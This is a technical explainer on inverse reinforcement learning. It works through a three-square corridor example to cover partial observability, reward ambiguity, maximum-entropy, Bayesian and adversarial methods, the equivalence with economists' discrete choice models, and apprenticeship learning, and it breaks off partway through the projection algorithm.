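# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations: why the reward is hard to recover in large, partially observed environments

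## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each combination of situation and action. It assumes that the agent acts to collect a large total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. That works well where the reward is easy to write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has an equally short formula for a clean table or a well-driven car, but many people can be filmed cleaning a table or driving a car.

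Similar ideas appeared earlier in other fields. Control engineers have worked on inverse optimal control since Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper on linear systems, and economists estimate preferences from sequences of choices using dynamic discrete choice models. In machine learning, "demonstrator" (or "expert") usually means the person or agent whose behaviour supplies the data, and "learner" means the system that observes that behaviour and infers the reward.

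### A corridor with three squares

A small example illustrates most of the terms. A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging point on square 3. The squares are the states. The robot has two actions, left and right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here every transition probability is 0 or 1, but if the floor were slippery, some would fall between.

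The reward $R(s)$ is 1 for every time step on square 3 and 0 elsewhere. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Take the policy $\pi$ "always go right". Its value in a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

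$$V^{\pi}(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

On square 3 the robot collects 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Square 2 is one step away and worth 9, and square 1 is worth 8.1. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted total if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$.

| Square | Value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
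|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |

A policy is optimal when it picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Going right has the highest Q-value on all three squares, so always going right is optimal. In some papers, the reward also depends on the action or on the state it leads to, but the definitions hardly change.

### When the robot cannot see where it is

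So far the robot has known which square it is in. Most early IRL algorithms likewise assumed that the demonstrator knows the exact state. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, objected that experts often act well with limited senses. They instead used the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,z)$, the probability of perceiving $z$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in $s'$.

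An agent in a POMDP could in principle choose its action by looking at its whole history of actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so most methods work with a belief instead: a probability distribution $b$ over the possible current states. After each action and observation the agent revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(z\mid b,a)}$$

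Suppose the robot has lost its position sensor and has only a lamp, which lights with probability 0.8 on square 3 and 0.2 on the other two. The robot's belief is split evenly between squares 1 and 2. It steps right, which shifts the even split to squares 2 and 3. Then the lamp lights. Square 2 gets a weight of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ and square 3 a weight of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The weights add up to 0.5, which was the probability that the lamp would light after the step. Dividing each weight by 0.5 gives a belief of 0.2 in square 2 and 0.8 in square 3.

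The belief keeps everything in the history that bears on the future. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with its own equation for the best achievable value:

$$V^{*}(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{z}P(z\mid b,a)\,V^{*}(b')\Big]$$

The price is that three squares have turned into a continuum of possible beliefs.

In this corridor, the robot's belief about its position does not affect its behaviour, because right is the best action on every square. The belief would matter if the charger were on square 2. A robot on square 3 that believed it was on square 1 would then step right, into the wall. An observer who saw the true square but did not know the robot's belief would conclude that the robot prefers to be at the right-hand wall.

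### From the behaviour back to the reward

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In his statement, which Choi and Kim quote, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. This formulation allows for an agent that observes only part of its environment, such as a robot guided only by a lamp, and it requires observations of the agent in more than one setting, such as several different corridors.

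The version that the field then worked on is narrower. Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), started from a single fully visible MDP with the reward missing, and from a demonstrator whose policy is optimal. They described the set of all rewards that fit. A reward $R$ makes the policy $\pi$ optimal if and only if no single departure from the policy does better:

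$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\ \ge\ Q^{\pi}(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

When the reward depends only on the state, the condition becomes a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The robot collects the reward of its current square whichever way it then moves, so that term cancels, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out. What remains is a comparison between the values of the squares the two actions lead to. Write $T_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $T_a$ for the matrix under action $a$. The values under the policy are $(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R$, and the condition is

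$$(T_\pi-T_a)\,(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every action } a$$

with the inequality holding in every row.

Now suppose the learner watches the robot go right from every square and knows everything about the corridor except the rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The values under "always right" are $10r_3$ on square 3, $r_2+9r_3$ on square 2 and $r_1+0.9r_2+8.1r_3$ on square 1. For right to be at least as good as left, the rewards must satisfy

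- on square 1: $r_1\le 0.1r_2+0.9r_3$
- on square 2: $r_1+0.9r_2\le 1.9r_3$
- on square 3: $r_2\le r_3$

The line for square 2 follows from the other two, so a complete and flawless demonstration places only two restrictions on three numbers. The true reward $(0,0,1)$ satisfies both, but so do other rewards. For example, $(-1,-1,0)$ penalizes the robot for every step it spends away from the charger and gives no reward for reaching it, while $(0.8,0,1)$ rewards the left end nearly as much as the charger, but not enough for the robot to stay there.

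The reward $(0,0,0)$ also satisfies the condition. If every reward is zero, then every value is zero, so both sides of every inequality are zero and the condition holds with equality. The same is true in any environment and for any behaviour, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good and therefore optimal. A constant reward such as $(5,5,5)$ has the same defect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a reward "trivial" if it gives all policies the same value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, still introduces IRL as an ill-posed problem.

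A later section covers how much of the reward a perfect demonstration can determine in general. Ng and Russell's more immediate problem was that an algorithm has to return a specific reward function, and one that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration.

### Picking one reward out of many

Their remedy was to add two preferences. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an explainer by Jordan Alexander, sets them out. The learner should prefer a reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, since a reward that barely separates good behaviour from bad explains little. It should also prefer small rewards, and in particular rewards that are zero in most states. Together these give an optimisation problem:

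$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{s}\Big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\ne\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{s}|R(s)|$$

The learner searches only over rewards that satisfy the optimality condition and stay below a fixed bound $R_{\max}$ in size. Without the bound, it could widen the margin without limit by scaling up the reward. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference for sparse rewards. Q-values are linear in the reward, so a standard linear programming solver can find the solution quickly.

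In the corridor the three margins add up to $3.42r_3-1.8r_1-1.62r_2$. With a bound of 1, the solution depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

| Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | Reward the program returns |
|---|---|
| below 1.62 | $(-1,-1,1)$ |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | $(-1,0,1)$ |
| 1.8 to 3.42 | $(0,0,1)$ |
| above 3.42 | $(0,0,0)$ |

For a fairly wide range of $\lambda$, the program returns exactly the true reward, $(0,0,1)$. It would also return $(0,0,1)$ for the robot with the reward $(0.8,0,1)$, and be wrong, because both robots have the same policy and the policy is the program's only evidence. The 1 on the charger comes from the bound, and the zeros come from the penalty. According to Rawat and Rust, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir showed in 2007 that the maximum-margin method amounts to finding the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards. That prior is sensible if the demonstrator's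 real reward is sparse, but the demonstration contains no evidence about whether it is.

Choi and Kim got better results by summing the margins over all the alternative actions than by using only the margin over the next-best action. The next-best margin can fail when several policies are optimal, because if a second action is exactly as good as the demonstrator's, the margin in that state is zero however poor the remaining actions are. With only two actions, as in the corridor, the two versions are the same.

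A learner usually has trajectories, which record the states the demonstrator visited and the actions it took there, rather than the whole policy. For this case Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and searched for the weights in rounds. The learner starts with a random policy and looks for weights that give the demonstrator a higher average total reward than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies found so far, and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy in the set. The search stops when the newest policy does about as well as the demonstrator. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which takes little computation in a corridor but a lot in almost any other environment.

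### Three models of the demonstrator

All of this assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. A single step left from square 1 would rule out the true reward $(0,0,1)$, even if the robot went right the next thousand times. People do make mistakes, so to learn from them, the learner needs a rule for how imperfect behaviour depends on the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three such rules.

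The simplest is optimality, the model of the previous pages. The demonstrator takes an action with positive probability only if that action has the highest Q-value under the best possible policy, written $Q^{*}$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \text{ only if }\ a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a')$$

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action some of the time, and better ones more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}$$

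The constant $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta=0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimality. It makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the corridor with $\beta=1$, the robot moves in the correct direction 85% of the time on square 2, where a wrong step sends it two squares from the charger, and 69% of the time on square 1, where a wrong step only wastes a turn.

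There is something odd about this robot. It evaluates each action with $Q^{*}$, the total it would collect if it acted perfectly from the next step onwards, and then it does not act perfectly. The maximum causal entropy model removes the inconsistency by changing the goal. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(R(s_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

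Here $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The best policy for this goal has the same exponential form,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

but with a "soft" Q-value that takes the demonstrator's own future wavering into account:

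$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)$$

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection, in which case it is slower. A traveller who never makes mistakes takes the route with connections, but one who expects to make occasional mistakes may well prefer the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures this caution.

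In the corridor, with the true reward and with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both set to 1, the three models predict the following chances of a step to the right:

| Square | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 71% | 74% |

The two noisy models are similar here but not identical, so a learner that fits the wrong one will distort the reward slightly to compensate for the difference.

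Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the entropy model the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Its popularity owes much to convenient mathematics, but what the randomness represents is less settled. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula from models in which the person always takes the best action, but the payoffs include small shocks that only the person can see. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution), the choices look to the observer exactly like those of an entropy maximiser. So a step to the left might be a mistake, a taste for variety, or a sensible response to something the learner did not record. The last two explanations can produce identical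 data.

### What the learner takes for granted

IRL makes five assumptions, and most of its difficulty in large or partially observed environments arises when one or more of them fail.

1. A fixed reward exists. The demonstrator's aims fit into one function that assigns numbers to states or actions, and the function stays the same while the learner watches. Skalse and Abate note that some natural preferences do not fit into any reward function.

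2. The demonstrator pursues the reward in a way the learner knows. For people this is a very large assumption, since a full account of how preferences turn into behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

3. The learner knows the dynamics, or can at least sample them by trying actions out. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is a recent example of work that takes the transition probabilities as given. The discount factor belongs here too. In the corridor, if square 2 pays nothing, the demonstration shows only that $r_1$ is at most $\gamma r_3$. A learner that assumes 0.9 when the robot's real discount factor is 0.5 will accept rewards for the left end that the robot's behaviour in fact rules out.

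4. The learner sees what the demonstrator sees. The robot that walked into the wall because it was mistaken about its position is the simplest case of what happens otherwise.

5. The data cover the states that matter. Suppose that the left end pays 0.95 per step and the charger pays 1. A robot that starts on square 1 will stay there, because the walk to the charger costs more than it gains. The same robot, started on square 2, will go right and remain at the charger, exactly as if the left end paid nothing. A learner that never sees a start from square 1 cannot tell these rewards apart.

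Researchers disagree about how much of this list they need, largely because they want different things from a demonstration. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that look for the objective behind it, but a reward inferred in order to copy behaviour need not be the true one. It is more useful to separate three views by what they count as success. The first is that the learner should recover the reward itself, which Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, considered the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The second is that a policy that performs about as well as the expert is enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that finds such a policy, though it may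 never find the expert's reward. The third is that demonstrations are one kind of evidence, which the learner should combine with comparisons, intermediate scores or written instructions from the people whose objective it is trying to learn.

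## The case for recovering the reward

Ng and Russell preferred the reward to the policy partly because the reward is shorter. In chess, the reward fits on one line, while a policy must include a move for every possible position. If the corridor had a thousand squares, with the charger on square 600, the policy would be a list of a thousand directions, but the reward would still contain only one nonzero number. A learner should therefore need fewer demonstrations to estimate the reward than the policy, provided the reward really is that simple.

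A reward also stays useful when the environment changes. Suppose a technician wires a new motor into the three-square robot backwards, so that the command "right" moves it left. A learner that copied the policy keeps giving the command "right" and pins the robot against the left wall. A learner that recovered the reward $(0,0,1)$ plans again with the new transition probabilities and reaches the charger without another demonstration. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose engineers recovered a reward for footsteps from expert demonstrations and used it to plan steps on different terrain.

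The learner may even do better than its teacher. The maximum causal entropy robot sometimes steps left, and from square 1 it collects a discounted total of about 5.6. An exact copy of its policy collects the same. A learner that recovers the reward from the same behaviour and then plans without the bonus for randomness always goes right and collects 8.1.

### Predicting the response to an untried tax

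Economists also use rewards to predict how people will respond to policy changes that no government has yet made. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical summaries of past behaviour, which economists call reduced-form models, predict these responses poorly because people may choose differently when the rules change. A model of people's preferences, called a structural model, should predict them better because a new tax changes prices but not tastes. Rawat and Rust compare reduced-form models to imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly, and structural models to IRL.

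Their example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has hardly varied, so the data contain no Danes who faced a much lower one, and a model that imitates Danish car buyers has no basis for predicting how they would respond to it. A structural model can use differences in price instead. Buyers pay the tax as part of the price, and prices differ from car to car even when the tax rate stays the same, so the data can still show how buyers weigh money against a newer car.

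*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) estimates such a model from nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying and selling cars, then simulates the whole market under other tax rates. In the simulations, Denmark could raise its total revenue by cutting the tax on new cars. If it also raised the fuel tax, welfare and car ownership would also rise, while driving and CO2 emissions would fall. The welfare claim, at least, requires knowing preferences, since a record of who bought which car does not show how much the buyer gained from it.

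Researchers can seldom check such predictions, but field experiments sometimes let them. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues (2026), who fitted a structural model to the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

### One model, two derivations

The economists' hidden shocks lead to the same choice formula as the entropy bonus, and the match extends to the values behind the choices. Write $\varepsilon(a)$ for the shock to action $a$, so that the person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale $\alpha$, the best action is worth on average

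$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big]=\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

This is the value of the state before the shocks arrive. Using it as the value of the next state turns the equation for $Q$ into the equation for the soft Q-value.

An entropy maximiser, which has no hidden payoffs, picks action probabilities $q$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a)+\alpha H(q)$, and the maximum is again $\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for $\alpha=1$ that the models with and without hidden payoffs have the same Q-values and policy, and therefore the same distribution of trajectories.

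The entropy bonus has a meaning in the economists' story as well: it equals the average shock that comes with the chosen action. When two actions are equally good, the person takes the one with the larger shock and gains 0.69 on average (with $\alpha=1$), which is the entropy of a coin toss. Rawat and Rust, writing in August 2026, set out the correspondence in detail. In outline:

| Dynamic discrete choice | Maximum causal entropy IRL |
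|---|---|
| Conditional choice probability | Policy |
| Choice-specific value | Soft Q-value |
| Smoothed Bellman equation | Soft Bellman equation |
| Scale of the hidden shocks | Weight of the entropy bonus |
| Average shock of the chosen action | Entropy bonus |

Rust derived the smoothed equation in 1988. Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at it in 2017 with soft Q-learning, an algorithm that finds the soft Q-values by trial and error.

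The equivalence weakens one argument for recovering the reward. A learner that always goes right earns 8.1 to the noisy robot's 5.6 only if the robot's steps to the left are mistakes, or reflect a taste for variety that the learner need not share. If those steps are responses to hidden payoffs, the robot's own policy is worth about 11.1 to it, and always going right would lower that to 8.1. The demonstrations look the same in both cases.

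### Maximum entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues built an IRL algorithm on this model in 2008. The learner writes the reward as $R_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, a weighted sum of features $\phi$, and looks for the weights that make the demonstrated trajectories most probable. The model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$p_\theta(\tau)\ \propto\ p(s_0)\prod_t T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\exp\big(\gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

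When each action has only one possible outcome, an extra unit of discounted reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. When outcomes are partly random, the formula overstates the probability of lucky trajectories, as if the demonstrator could choose the random outcomes, and so it describes a risk-seeking demonstrator. The 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices.

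To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, the learner divides it by its sum over all possible trajectories. The derivative of the logarithm of that sum is an average over the trajectories that the current weights predict. The gradient of the log-likelihood per trajectory is therefore a difference between two averages:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

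These averages are the demonstrator's and the learner's feature counts. The causal version has the same gradient, with the learner's feature counts computed under its soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$.

In the corridor, each square is a feature, so the counts are the discounted time spent on each square. The demonstrator is the noisy robot, starting from square 1. The learner begins with a reward of zero on every square, so the model predicts random steps.

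| Square | Demonstrator's count | Learner's count | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.5 | +3.1 |

The learner raises the reward of square 3, where the demonstrator spent more time than the model predicted, and lowers the other two. It then computes new predictions in two passes. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation under the new reward to get a policy. A forward pass follows that policy from the starting square and adds up the expected time on each square. The learner updates the weights again and repeats both passes until the expected times match the demonstrator's.

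With enough demonstrations, the search ends at $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, which is the true reward minus a third. The starting point determines this constant because each column of counts adds up to 10, so the updates never change the sum of the three rewards. A flawless robot's demonstrations give the learner only two inequalities, but a learner that knows $\alpha$ can use a noisy robot's error rate on each square to work out how much reward each error loses.

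The method's name comes from a second way to derive the same answer, in which the learner picks the policy with the highest entropy among all those whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. This choice adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data they had held back.

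Planning takes the most computation in every round. Economists' nested fixed-point algorithm, which Rust introduced in the 1980s, has the same structure, with an outer loop that searches over preferences and an inner loop that solves the Bellman equation for each candidate. In their classic forms, both algorithms need a list of all the states and a model of the transitions. Guided cost learning, from 2016, replaced the hand-made features with a neural network and ran only a few planning steps per update. It reweighted sampled trajectories to correct for the unfinished planning.

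### Bayesian IRL

Maximum entropy IRL returns one reward, however thin the data. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, from 2007, instead gives a probability distribution over rewards:

$$P(R\mid D)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_t\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s_t,a')\big)}$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the probability the learner assigns to the reward $R$ before observing the demonstrations $D$. The product is the likelihood under the Boltzmann-rational model.

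Suppose the learner considers only two rewards, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$, and thinks they are equally likely. With $\beta=1$, a robot with the reward $(0,0,1)$ steps right 69% of the time from square 1. A robot with the reward $(0.8,0,1)$ loses very little by staying at the left end, so it steps right only 52% of the time. If the learner sees ten moves from square 1, seven to the right and three to the left, the probability of $(0,0,1)$ rises from 50% to 66%. A hundred moves in the same proportion raise it above 99%.

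Most problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so the learner samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The learner starts from some reward, proposes a small change, solves the MDP for the changed reward and compares the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. It moves to the new reward if that reward is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. Over many repetitions, the learner visits each region of possible rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. It can then plan for the average reward, or act cautiously where plausible rewards disagree.

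Each proposal requires another round of planning. Rawat and Rust also note that, because the model scores each choice separately, it assigns a higher probability to paths with fewer branches than to equally rewarding paths with more. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this bias because its soft Q-values account for later branching.

### Adversarial IRL

In many environments the learner has no transition probabilities to plan with and can only try actions out. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a method from image generation, in which one neural network learns to distinguish real data from fakes while another learns to make better fakes. Here the real data are the demonstrations and the fakes are the behaviour of the learner's own policy $\pi$. The network that distinguishes them is the discriminator. Its output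 $D$ is the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, and it has a special form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The learner has to train only $f$, because it knows its own policy and can fill in $\pi(a\mid s)$. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. It adjusts $f$ so that $D$ is high on the demonstrations and low on its own behaviour.
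3. It improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, and returns to step 1.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

At the optimum the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, and even the best discriminator can only guess. Then $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere, which requires $\exp f=\pi_E$, or

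$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)$$

with $\alpha=1$. The right-hand side is the advantage function, which compares an action with the overall value of the state. The special form matters because a discriminator without $\pi$ in its formula would also end at $\tfrac12$ everywhere, and nothing about the reward would remain in it. That is the case in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that aims only to copy the behaviour.

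The advantage counts as a reward, since an agent that maximises it together with the entropy bonus behaves just like the demonstrator. But it is only the logarithm of the policy, so it fails where the policy fails. In the corridor, the advantage is higher for "right" than for "left" on every square, so after the technician's rewiring, a learner that optimises it still gives the command "right" everywhere and ends up at the wrong wall.

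Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ are potential-based shaping. They add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract that of the current one, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They can absorb the values of the states, leaving $g$ to represent the reward alone. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, but only under conditions that Kang spells out. The true reward must depend only on the state, and an action taken in a given state must always lead to the same next state. A chain of links must also connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either from the same state in one step. Training must reach the exact optimum. The corridor satisfies the conditions on the environment, but a slippery floor would make the outcomes of actions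 uncertain and so break one of them. $f$ would then vary with the square where the robot landed, whereas the advantage depends on the average over all the squares where it might have landed.

To test transfer, Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They recovered a reward from its behaviour, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so that it needed a new gait. These are the average scores with the damaged body:

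| What the ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
| Recovered reward that depends only on the state | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the recovered reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, while the copied policy did not move it forwards at all. This is good evidence that rewards transfer better than policies, although the ant scored less than half as much with the recovered reward as with the true one. Restricting the reward to states also cut the score from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on another simulated runner, whose body did not change. The demonstrators in these tests were agents that the researchers had trained on a reward they had chosen, so there was certainly a single reward to find, but we can only assume that there is one when the demonstrators are people.

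### What each method returns when many rewards fit

If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, even unlimited data from a noisy demonstrator leave many candidates. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all of them:

$$R_u(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,u(s')$$

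Any function $u$ of the state works, and $u=0$ gives the advantage. Every method therefore needs a way to choose $u$, whether or not its users think of it as a choice.

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Maximum margin | The reward with the best combination of wide margins and few non-zero entries |
| Maximum entropy | One of the best-fitting rewards, which depends on the features, the starting point and any penalty on the weights |
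| Bayesian | A distribution in which equally well-fitting rewards keep the relative odds they had in the prior |
| Adversarial, with $g$ free to depend on the action | The advantage, split arbitrarily between $g$ and $h$ |
| Adversarial, with $g$ limited to states | The true reward up to a constant, if Kang's conditions hold |
| Least squares | A single standard representative of the set |
| Discrete choice with an anchor action | The true reward, if the anchor is right |

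Belomestny and colleagues propose the least-squares rule as a way to pick one representative, and they do not claim that it finds the demonstrator's actual reward.

An anchor action is one whose payoff the researcher already knows in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its payoff is the price of a new engine. The choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values, and one known payoff per state is enough to turn those differences into rewards. Lee and colleagues combined an anchor action with adversarial IRL in their 2026 study of serialised fiction, where readers can always stop reading and receive a payoff of zero. The anchor let them estimate rewards that depend on the action, which state-only adversarial IRL cannot do. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly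 but mispredict what people will do after a change.

The choice among rewards makes no difference as long as the learner stays in the demonstrator's environment. Two flawless robots with the rewards $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$ behave identically in the three-square corridor. If the corridor gains two empty squares before the charger, the robot with $(0,0,1)$ still walks to the charger from the left end, but the other stays put, because staying now yields a total reward of 8 and walking only about 7.4. A learner that picked the wrong reward would therefore mispredict the robot in the longer corridor, where it needed the reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward in a city. If that reward mixes the drivers' preferences with the patterns of city traffic, the car may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside.

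## The case for matching behaviour without knowing the reward

In the three-square corridor, the rewards $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$ make the same steps optimal, so a learner that only has to replace the robot there does not need to know which reward the robot has. Apprenticeship learning starts from this observation and aims only for a policy that earns about as much as the expert's under the expert's own reward. Abbeel and Ng came to this approach through driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how a driver weighs speed against following distance, lane choice and distance from the kerb.

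### A bound that holds for every weighting

Like Ng and Russell, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts $\mu(\pi)$, the expected discounted total of each feature:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

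Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's counts. The difference in value between the learner and the expert is

$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)|\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ \|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. If the learner's counts are within 0.1 of the expert's, its value is also within 0.1 of the expert's value for every reward these features can express. Maximum entropy IRL matches the same counts, but only to find the weights.

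The learner has to estimate the expert's counts from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that the following number is enough for a gap of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 1 with 95% probability, this comes to about 1,750 demonstrations. This worst-case figure does not depend on the number of states, so it would be the same in a corridor of a million squares.

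### The projection algorithm with two features

To find a policy with the right counts, the learner can use Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm:

1. Start with any policy and take its counts as the current point.
2. Subtract the current point from the expert's counts and use the difference as reward weights.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights, and its counts.
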